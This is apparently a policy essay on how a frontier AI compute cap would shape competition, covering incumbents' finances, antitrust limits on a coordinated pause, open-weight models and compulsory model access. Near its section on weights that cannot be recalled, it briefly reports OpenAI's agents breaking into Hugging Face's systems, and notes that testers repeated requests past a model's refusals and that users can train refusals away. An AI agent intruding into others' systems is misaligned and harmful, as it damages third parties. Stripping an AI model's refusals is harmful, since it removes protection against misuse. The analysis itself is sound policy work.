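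The argument continued after Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed five principles for legislation, including government power to block unsafe models and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, that regulating frontier laboratories lets incumbents write the rules and "close the club". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports the opposite complaint from Representative Greg Casar, who considers slowing down inadequate and wants a ban on AI too powerful to control.

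Le Pogam has a point about who gets consulted, but rules that apply only near the frontier don't affect most start-ups until they become serious competitors. The critics have a stronger case about evaluators. Sacks disputes the independence of METR, the evaluation group Amodei named, because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it.

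A FLOP cap leaves less to evaluators' judgement than risk assessment does. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press risk assessors to declare their models safe, and says bias in an assessor's judgement would be hard to prove. If a company bribed officials to ignore forbidden use of its chips, the breach would be clearer to investigators. Under a simple cap, companies would therefore do better to influence how the rule is written. MIRI's draft would give them more opportunities to influence officials after it took effect, because officials would approve individual runs and techniques.

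### An incumbent's balance sheet

Anthropic's finances are better documented than OpenAI's because it had to publish a prospectus, which confirms its sales of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Other important figures, including its ten-year computing commitments of at least $518 billion, have been reported but not confirmed. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) values the company at about $1.5 trillion at the share sale.

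| | Cap of 10^24 FLOP, with MIRI's exemption and research ban | Cap of 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre's level |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of existing models | Protected from better new models | Little protection, since rivals can train larger ones |
| Research spending | Falls sharply | Continues, but the largest run stays near $1 billion |
| Chips and computing contracts | Useful almost only for serving customers | Useful for experiments, runs at the cap and customers |
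| Growth | More customers for the same models | Better algorithms, and more scale up to the cap |
| Valuation | Loses the value of all stronger future models | Loses the value of scaling past 10^27 |

The lower cap would save Anthropic money only if the company could stop paying for the chips it uses for training, research and internal work. Those uses took at least $5.9 billion of its computing bill in the first half of 2026, by Tom's Hardware's calculation, or nearly $12 billion a year. But Anthropic reportedly can't cancel about 80 percent of its commitments, and that share averages some $41 billion a year. Sales at the first-half pace, about $33 billion a year, wouldn't cover that.

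Suppose investors would pay 20 times annual profit for a company whose products no longer improved. Anthropic would then have to earn $75 billion a year to be worth $1.5 trillion. To earn that and pay for its committed computing, it would need sales of about $116 billion, before counting salaries and taxes. That is three and a half times the first-half pace. It might get there by using the chips freed from training to meet unserved demand. If sales levelled off sooner, its shareholders would lose heavily from a cap, even one that protected its models perfectly.

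OpenAI has published less. Townhall cites a reported loss of about $14 billion for 2026, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was on course to spend $9 billion on research computing in 2025. Its research spending is probably higher in 2026. A halt might therefore bring it close to breaking even, but only if it too could get out of its contracts.

A cap of 10^27 would suit a rich company slightly behind the leaders. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025, according to Townhall, and could easily pay for runs at the limit. OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer stay ahead of it by training larger models. Companies that sell or rent out chips would have reason to oppose either cap, so anyone who expects the industry to capture the law has to explain which part of the industry would win.

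Share prices offer a little evidence. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of Amodei's November essay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, even though the company had just announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. But Amodei also described replacing outside software with programs built in-house with Claude's help, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) links that passage to a fall in the shares of Salesforce and Adobe. Investors' reaction to a six-week delay is also weak evidence of how they would react to a cap that might last decades.

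### When rivals may agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn some agreements per se, without considering any justification, and these normally include deals between competitors to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a coordinated pause could be condemned per se, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

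The antitrust risk of a pause depends on its design. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. A formal pact carries the most risk. Felstead finds it easier to defend an intermediate design, in which each company signs separately with a common auditor that can trigger a pause. Even then, one company's failed test would restrict another's output. The commitments, notifications and penalties that make a pause work also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

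Good intentions may not be much of a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company would have to spend years in litigation to find out. Joint work on safety is easier to defend if each company still sets its own development schedule. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for such work than the argument over a special waiver suggests.

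On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the executives' public statements. Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption, and a colleague then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs can try to prove harm to competition without proving a selfish motive, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

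Felstead expects the antitrust problem largely to disappear if Congress imposes the limit, because a company that obeys a statutory cap isn't conspiring with its rivals. US courts generally allow competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Companies could therefore jointly ask Congress for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but they would take a serious legal risk by agreeing on one themselves. Even under a statutory cap, they could not legally agree on prices for their old models.

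In September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" but did not order anyone to join (New York State Assembly, 2026).

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened a public inquiry in February 2026 into possible new guidance on collaborations among competitors. The inquiry followed the withdrawal of guidelines from 2000, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). It covers collaboration in general, but several respondents asked the agencies to protect AI safety work. In new guidance, the agencies could say when a pause should be judged under the rule of reason, but that guidance would not bind private plaintiffs.

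### Evidence that would show capture

The details a company requests in a cap would be better evidence of regulatory capture than its support for the idea. A request for a low threshold and a permanent exemption for existing models would be the most suspicious, especially if the company had resisted a retirement date. It would also be suspicious if the company asked to delay the cap until just after its own largest training run finished, or pushed for permits based on past use or counting rules that ignore discarded trial runs. US lobbying disclosures list spending and subjects but usually not the wording a company wanted, so investigators would need proposed amendments and records of meetings.

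The antitrust dispute offers an early test of this kind. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering safety work. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. If the exemption they sought also protected agreements on prices or customers, safety would be a poor explanation for the request.

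Anthropic's record so far is mixed. The company first opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill and then gave it hedged support, according to the AI Now Institute. A firm desperate for any barrier to entry would have backed the bill from the start, though one that wanted better terms might have acted as Anthropic did. Townhall complained in September 2026 that Amodei had left out product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more. In November he called for keeping existing liability and letting states impose stricter rules in many areas, according to Mynavi News.

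Il Foglio's theory of raising rivals' costs fits Amodei's demand for evaluators, because Anthropic had already accepted them and wanted competitors to do the same. The theory fits his proposed waiting period less well, because Anthropic has tried a 14-day wait and his law would make it wait at least four times as long.

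## Open-weight models near the cap as competition for incumbents

Owners of closed models would profit less from a cap if newcomers could download an open-weight model nearly as good. Without a cap, a downloaded model soon loses much of its value because better models replace it. Under MIRI's cap, nobody could lawfully train such a model again, but anyone with a copy could keep using it.

Like DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, Kimi K2.5 is an open model just above the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The Chinese developer Moonshot released it in January 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A start-up could download K2.5 and give it the 10^23 FLOP of further training that the draft allows, which would cost about $100,000 at MIRI's price. Training its own model at the 10^24 FLOP limit would cost ten times as much.

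K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the same as Grok 4 (147.4), which was six months older and used roughly 86 times as much training compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a newcomer that trains from scratch at MIRI's limit would need 5.7 years to match Grok 4, but one that downloads K2.5 would match it immediately. That newcomer would still be behind the best closed models, since GPT-5.2 Pro, the leader when K2.5 came out, scored six points higher than K2.5.

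### How far open models trail closed ones

Analysts usually measure the gap between open and closed models as the time from a closed model's release to the release of the first open model that scores as well. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months, or 8 points on its index, in early 2026, up from three months and 7 points in its October 2025 estimate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave a range of four to eight months, based on outside data.

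Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made a similar calculation with another composite score, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, compared with 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. Hugging Face's autumn report puts the general lag at two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

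Open models tend to be further behind at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports similar lags for hacking and for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

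| Measure | Date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability, Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days (177 for the best American model) |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Simulated network attacks, AISI | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |

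The lag in hacking ability had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models have narrowed the gap. But AISI doesn't know whether they can repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. One online comparison found that the lag was almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones, although the companies hosting the open models may have run them badly.

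These lags were measured in a market where open developers are allowed to keep training stronger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. A month later it was 93 days behind because no better open model had appeared. If a cap prevented better open models, the lag in days would grow for as long as the cap lasted. A four-month lag, which is a modest handicap while new releases keep resetting it, would then become a serious one.

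### Three places to set the cap

Whether open developers can close the gap depends on where the cap is set. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the best open models of spring 2026, took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26. They can represent the open and closed frontiers here, though stronger models of both kinds have come out since.

| Cap | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compute | Grok 4's compute | Cost of a run at the cap |
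|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | About 10 times the cap | 500 times the cap | $1 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | A tenth of the cap | 5 times the cap | $100 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | A hundredth of the cap | Half the cap | $1 billion |

A cap of 10^24 FLOP is below the compute used to train the best existing open and closed models. Firms that adapt the old open models compete with the owners of the old closed ones. A start-up that trains its own model at the cap competes mainly with the open models, which are better and free, so it would struggle to sell anything except a model with more recent knowledge or a specialised product. Open weights therefore help newcomers that adapt existing models but hurt those that train their own.

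With research allowed and g = 3, runs at the cap would match V4-Pro's effective compute after about two years, long before they matched Grok 4's. Under MIRI's research ban, they would match neither, and the gap between old open and closed models would change only through post-training. Open models have one advantage in post-training, which is that anyone may work on them. Developers have built more than 170,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to 凤凰网. If the law allowed each variant its own 10^23 FLOP, a hundred firms could each try a different way to improve the same base model and share what worked.

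A cap of 10^26 FLOP falls between V4-Pro and Grok 4. Open developers could still use ten times V4-Pro's compute, but nobody could train a successor to Grok 4 with as much compute as Grok 4 used. The 50-fold difference in compute would shrink to fivefold, and better algorithms would make up the rest in about 18 months at g = 3. Under a research ban, the fivefold difference would remain. A cap between the two models is the best position for competition from open weights, because it binds the leaders first. It would be hard to set one there deliberately, because developers rarely publish the compute behind their best closed models, and both frontiers would have moved by the time negotiators agreed on a figure.

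Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, everyone can keep scaling at first, so the gap between open developers and the leaders might widen until the leaders reach the cap. Open developers could then catch up with leaders that could no longer scale, if someone were willing to spend a billion dollars on a model and give it away. DeepSeek tripled the training compute of its main model between V3 in December 2024 and V4-Pro in April 2026. At that pace, it would need nearly six years to get from V4-Pro to the cap, and during that time it would be held back by money rather than by the law.

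### How much pressure open models put on incumbents

R1 would be a weak competitor. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that hardly anyone used it for economically valuable work. The paper describes GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both from 2026, as capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. A cap that exempted all models existing on its start date would preserve these stronger models too.

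Competition from open-weight models already shows in prices. GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million tokens of output and Claude Fable 5 costs $50, yet GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 in one test of web page design, 凤凰网 reports. Vercel, which routes developers' requests to many models, found that open models handled more than 71 percent of its tokens in September 2026, up from 7 percent at the end of 2025. They received only about 23 percent of the estimated spending, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, so the average closed token cost about eight times as much as the average open one. Vercel's customers may not be typical, but its figures suggest that open models hold down prices for routine work while buyers still pay a large premium for the best model on hard tasks. If a cap froze the gap between open and closed models, the owners of closed models could probably keep charging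 that premium.

Running a large model takes expensive hardware even when the weights are free. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The best model that fits on one server trailed by ten points, and the best that fits on a single GPU trailed by 23. A small firm that wants to run a model on its own machines therefore loses more capability by using a smaller model than by using an open one.

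MIRI's draft would make it harder for start-ups to compete using open-weight models. The 16 H100s it leaves unmonitored cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. The largest Chinese open model from the first seven months of 2026 has 2.78 trillion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, its weights would need about 1,390 gigabytes, more than those chips can hold. A start-up would have to run it in an inspected facility, most likely on rented chips. Some of the profit that open-weight models take from OpenAI and Anthropic would then go to Amazon, Google and the other large owners of chips.

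Licences are a smaller obstacle for now. Epoch AI classifies the weights of K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120B as unrestricted, but those of Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted. A firm that dislikes one model's licence can usually wait a few months for a model with a better one. It could not do so if the list of models were closed to new entries, so a restriction that few people notice today might keep a firm out of a market for a decade.

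Publishers also leave out most of what another developer would need to understand or rebuild a model. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of its training data. Without one, a firm updating somebody else's model has to guess which older text to mix in to preserve what the model learned earlier in training. A public consortium in Switzerland has shown that more openness is possible by releasing its model's weights, data and training code together.

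### Few publishers, and they can stop

Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, another routing service, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were also adaptations of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻. The main exceptions came from Thinking Machines Lab, Nvidia and Arcee AI.

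The supply of open-weight models broadened a little at the end of the year. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in the same week that Moonshot published those of K3.1 Pro. Ergo followed on 1 December. Still, a decision in Beijing or Washington could cut off most new releases of the most capable open-weight models. The US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

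Publishers may also stop releasing open weights for their own reasons. Alibaba built its following with open Qwen models, but Qwen4-Max, which it launched in November, is available only through its own service (TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists it among the month's closed releases). A cap would give other publishers a stronger reason to do the same. A developer gives up little revenue by releasing a model that will be out of date within a year, but if nobody could lawfully train a better one, that model might earn money for decades. A firm that saw a cap coming would probably keep its last large model closed, leaving newcomers with the previous one.

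Nvidia and AMD would have reason to keep releasing open-weight models even if Alibaba and Moonshot stopped. Hugging Face notes that both chip companies publish many models tuned for their own hardware, so the releases partly advertise their chips. AMD's largest releases, though, have been conversions of other developers' models.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Nobody can recall downloaded weights. According to AISI, a developer that releases a model's weights also can no longer watch for misuse, ban users or improve the safeguards on copies already in circulation. Users can often train away a model's refusals. AISI's testers repeated their requests when DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused some of their hacking tasks.

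In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers used the open model GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Defenders also benefit from open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes releasing models with dangerous abilities, replies that attackers adapt within a week but hospitals cannot, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

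A cap sharpens the conflict between competition and safety. AISI treats the months between a closed model and its open equivalent as time for defenders to prepare. If a cap below both the open and closed frontiers came with a research ban, the most dangerous abilities of today's closed models might never reach open ones. That frozen gap would give people worried about catastrophe the protection they want, but it would also protect the incumbents' business. A cap between the two frontiers would let open developers narrow the gap, which would be better for competition but worse for defenders.

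AI 2040 prioritizes control. Under its plan, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it, existing companies would train new models in monitored data centres, below a ceiling that the United States and China would raise together. Everyone in the world could use these models, but the plan would ban further advanced open-weight models, so people would use the new models on someone else's machines.

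One critic objected in an online discussion that, under the plan, all advanced inference would run on computers that governments could monitor. The plan promises some consumers that nobody will store their queries, but limits the strictest form of that promise to the computing power of 100,000 H100s worldwide. The critic saw little to stop governments from breaking the promise. He also pointed out that open weights let a mid-sized company run a model on servers it physically controls.

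One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work acceptably without the ban and with far more private inference. When another participant predicted that terrorists would use open models to engineer pandemics, an author agreed that they probably would eventually, but thought that the defences the plan builds in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes. This answer relies heavily on defences that don't exist yet. The exchange shows that the ban, which is mainly meant to limit misuse, is a separable part of the plan. The ban would also hurt newcomers less than the same ban would under MIRI's draft, because AI 2040 requires companies to publish their training methods. A newcomer that couldn't download a model could use those methods to train its own, if it could get the chips.

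### Release as a condition of permission to train

Governments could maintain the supply of open-weight models by requiring developers to publish the weights of any model they get permission to train at the cap. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could attach this condition when they approve a training run.

The rule would favour incumbents if it applied to everyone. A start-up would have to give away the only model it owned, while OpenAI kept its exempt above-cap models closed. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the rule only to firms that already own an above-cap model or a large chip fleet. They could go further and require firms to release an old closed model in return for permission to update it, but that would amount to compulsory access.

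The danger of a mandatory release rule depends on the level of the cap. Models trained at 10^24 FLOP would at first be weaker than open models already in circulation, so publishing them would add little risk. After about two years at g = 3, they would be as good as V4-Pro, and each release could then make new abilities available to everyone. The rule would have to include a safety test and allow the release of only those models that passed. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, new models might be the strongest in the world, and a mistake in testing them would be permanent. Requiring release at that level would defeat much of the purpose of the cap.

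Developers also need a way to recover their costs. A firm might earn back the cost of a $1 million run by selling services around a published model, but would be unlikely to earn back $1 billion that way. Letting developers wait a year or two before publishing would help, much as a patent gives an inventor a period of exclusive use. Regulators could require developers to publish the training recipe as well as the weights. Under MIRI's draft, this would reveal no forbidden research, because monitored runs may use only approved methods. Copyright might prevent developers from publishing the training data, though.

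Under a low cap, it therefore seems reasonable to require large firms, and only large firms, to release their models after a delay and a safety test. Newcomers would get a steady supply of well-documented base models that they could adapt cheaply. Under a research ban, though, these models would all be weaker than the closed models exempt from the cap, so the owners of the closed models would face little competition from them.

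## Compulsory access to the strongest existing models

Governments could order owners of the strongest closed models to give newcomers access, rather than relying on open weights. How much this would help newcomers depends on what the owners have to provide.

### Four degrees of access

The mildest duty would require the owner to sell access to its model on equal terms, even to competitors, through an interface (an API) that lets customers' software send requests to the owner's servers and receive answers. The owner could no longer refuse rivals or reserve the best version for its own products, but it would still run the model and could change what customers receive. For example, TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists 1 December 2026 as the date when Google would start sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model with different prices and behaviour. An access right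 would therefore have to specify a fixed version.

A right to fine-tune goes further. The customer supplies training examples, and the owner's servers use them to make a private version of the model suited to, say, tax law. That version still depends on the owner. When OpenAI shuts down GPT-5 in December 2026, customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). A compute cap could also limit how much each customer can fine-tune. If the law gave each base model a single allowance for further training, to stop owners from getting around the cap with many small runs, all the model's customers would have to share that allowance.

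A right to train on outputs would let a newcomer build a model from the incumbent's answers. Developers' contracts often forbid this. AI Central's *Access Revoked* notes, for example, that Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from using its models to build competing AI. With this right, the newcomer could stop relying on the incumbent, but the cap would still limit the size of its model. The right would be of almost no use for the largest models under Aguirre's accounting, which counts the incumbent model's compute toward the new model's total.

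With a licence to the weights, the newcomer gets a copy of the model and runs it on its own or rented chips.

| Right | What the owner loses | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface | Power to refuse rivals or favour its own products | The model, the servers and, unless someone regulates it, the price |
| Fine-tuning | Sole power to adapt the model | The base model and the choice of when to retire it |
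| Training on outputs | The contractual ban on copying abilities | A lead over students that the cap keeps small |
| Licence to the weights | Control over who runs the model | Its chips, customers and knowledge of how to train |

### How owners have refused so far

The best-known refusals involved coding tools, which buy access to models from several developers and compete with the developers' own tools. Anthropic launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. That June it cut Windsurf's access to Claude, mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf had no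 direct access to Claude 4 when the model launched, though competing tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot seemed to. Windsurf's users could still connect through their own Anthropic accounts.

In August 2026 SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new models before then. Its contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would obey its terms, since Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. According to AI Central, xAI had used OpenAI's models to generate training data, which Musk called standard in the industry. OpenAI had some reason to worry that this would happen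 again, because SpaceX and Cursor had spent months training a model together (Fortune, 2026).

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but also that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of its traffic. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reported that users could use their own OpenAI accounts or a cloud service such as Microsoft Azure. Popular AI (2026) warned in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that a personal account would not replace the features that depend on Cursor's own access.

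The cutoff never happened because OpenAI extended access on the day of the deadline. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX covering its GPT-6 models, including Astra, its most advanced. The deal strengthens protections on the use of the models and their outputs, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Neither company has explained the reversal. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI.

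Cursor could bargain because it had other suppliers. One of them, Anthropic, promised it more capacity on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Under a low cap with a research ban, a tool maker could still turn to another owner of an old model, but no new supplier could appear with a model as good. Refusals by two or three owners might then put the tool maker out of business.

Developers sometimes refuse access because of what a model can do rather than who owns the customer. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

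### What competition law could require

An American firm acting alone may generally refuse to deal with a rival. *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022) explains the main exception. Under section 2 of the Sherman Act, a dominant firm may not monopolise a market by withholding something its rivals need to compete, which lawyers call an essential facility. Lower courts developed a four-part test: a monopolist controls the facility, a competitor can't reasonably duplicate it, the monopolist denies access, and providing access is feasible. Angelini applies this test to Apple's App Store.

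The Supreme Court greatly weakened this doctrine in *Trinko* (2004), a case about a telephone company's duty to help rivals use its network. The Court called forced sharing an "uncertain virtue" and said it had been very cautious about exceptions to the freedom to refuse to deal with rivals (Disruptive Competition Project, *Essential Facilities in Tech*). It also endorsed the legal scholar Phillip Areeda's view that no court should impose a duty to deal that it cannot adequately supervise. Maurer and Scotchmer conclude in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine* that the decision nearly abolished the doctrine. Guggenberger's *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy* (2021) argues for reviving it against online platforms. But a newcomer that sued for access to a model today would probably lose.

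A claim for compulsory access would have a better chance in Europe. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant firm from abusing its position, and the judgments in *Magill*, *Bronner* and *IMS* set out when a refusal to supply is an abuse. According to Zapata Sevilla's *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, a refusal qualifies only if the input is indispensable, the refusal is likely to eliminate competition in the market that depends on the input, and the owner has no objective justification. If intellectual property protects the input, the refusal must also prevent a new product from reaching the market. The *Microsoft* judgment of 2007 relaxed these conditions considerably. Lawyers still disagree about whether the input must be indispensable when a supplier cuts off an existing customer, as OpenAI planned to do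 with Cursor.

A cap would make it easier to show that a model is indispensable. Usually no law stops a rival from writing alternative software, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP would bar a newcomer from training a model on the scale of Grok 4. The newcomer would still have to show that it needed one particular model. If five or six firms owned comparable models, a court could tell it to buy from another firm. The newcomer would also have a weak case against a supplier that handled only 5 percent of the newcomer's traffic.

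Zapata Sevilla favours a strict test, because companies that have to share their models have less reason to improve them. That concern is reasonable in an uncapped market or under Aguirre's cap, but it matters much less under MIRI's draft, which forbids most of the investment that a strict test would encourage. Developers who expected compulsory access would also have less to gain from rushing to finish a giant training run before the cap began.

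He suggests that courts could relax the requirement that an input be indispensable and look more closely at the owner's reasons for refusing access, such as whether it gave up short-term profit to harm a rival. This test could favor either side in the Windsurf case. Kaplan's remark about OpenAI suggests an intent to withhold supply from a competitor, but a company that can sell all its capacity to other customers gives up little profit by refusing one.

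### Regulators, utilities and patents

Legislators could instead write the duty into law in advance. The EU's Digital Markets Act does this for large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers, but Zapata Sevilla (2024) found that the services it covers did not include general-purpose AI models. The AI Act requires developers to give technical documentation to firms that build on their models, but not to supply the models themselves. German law has extra rules for companies of "paramount significance" across markets, but its list of forbidden conduct may not include refusing access to a model.

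Competition authorities have mostly examined the markets around the models. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including how these might affect other firms' access to computing power. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta's terms for WhatsApp, which restricted rival AI assistants on the service. The US inquiry of February 2026 concerns collaboration between competitors. A newcomer could not use any of these actions to demand access to a model.

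Some economists and lawyers think regulators should wait. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026), from the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that imposing remedies in advance would harm innovation, partly because start-ups can beat larger rivals with better algorithms. The paper deals with training data rather than models. MIRI's research ban would largely take away start-ups' opportunity to compete through better algorithms.

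If governments imposed a duty to provide access, public-utility regulation would work better than lawsuits. A utility, such as an electricity network, must serve everyone in its area at prices a regulator approves. The regulator's staff check prices, quality and waiting times, providing the continuing supervision that Areeda thought courts could not. But such regulation is hard to end. Zapata Sevilla points out that access rules for telecommunications still seem to be expanding after more than 20 years of liberalisation.

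Patent law provides another precedent. World trade rules let governments authorise the use of a patent without the owner's consent, normally for adequate payment. American antitrust settlements have also forced companies to license their patents, and the best evidence on compulsory licensing comes from one of those settlements.

### The Bell decree of 1956

In 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T, which controlled most American telephone service, from Western Electric, its equipment manufacturer. Together with the research laboratory Bell Labs, they made up the Bell System. The 1956 settlement left the companies together but made them license all 7,820 of their existing patents for free. Bell had previously charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of a product's net sales price. The companies could charge reasonable royalties for later patents, and they had to stay out of other industries.

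Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how often later patents cited Bell's. They matched 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with 70,180 others that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. Other companies cited the two groups at similar rates until 1954. From 1955, when the terms of the settlement were becoming known, until 1960, these companies cited Bell's patents 17 percent more than they would have without it. The increase was 32 percent among young, small firms and individual inventors, and about 6 percent among everyone else.

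General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had licences from Bell, and their citations did not increase. This makes it less likely that Bell's fields were simply growing faster. Citations are an imperfect measure, though, because patent examiners add some of them.

The decree had no such effect in telecommunications equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's operating companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival that could use the patents for free still had few customers. In the later journal version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also find a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

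Bell built slightly less on its own patents afterwards, but the loss was smaller than the gain elsewhere, and its research spending kept pace with its revenue. Regulators let it earn a return on its investment, and it could still charge for new patents. Bell also appears to have exploited the cut-off date, since any patent published after the decree could earn royalties. In 1955 its pending patents began to take longer to reach publication than comparable ones. If an access law covered only models already on sale, a developer could similarly hold back its best model.

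Owners of AI models can control how products reach customers in some markets but not in others. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own coding tools and could favour them, as Bell favoured Western Electric. But programmers choose their own tools, whereas Bell owned the operating companies that were the main buyers of telephone equipment. An access duty should therefore work better for coding tools than the decree did for telephones. It should work better still in fields such as hospital scheduling, if the model owners don't sell their own products there.

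### How far patents resemble weights

Patented inventions and model weights both cost a lot to create and little to copy. But a patent is a published description of the invention, so a licence mainly removes the threat of a lawsuit. Because weights are secret, the owner has to deliver them together with the software that runs them, and the licensee then has to pay for chips to run the model.

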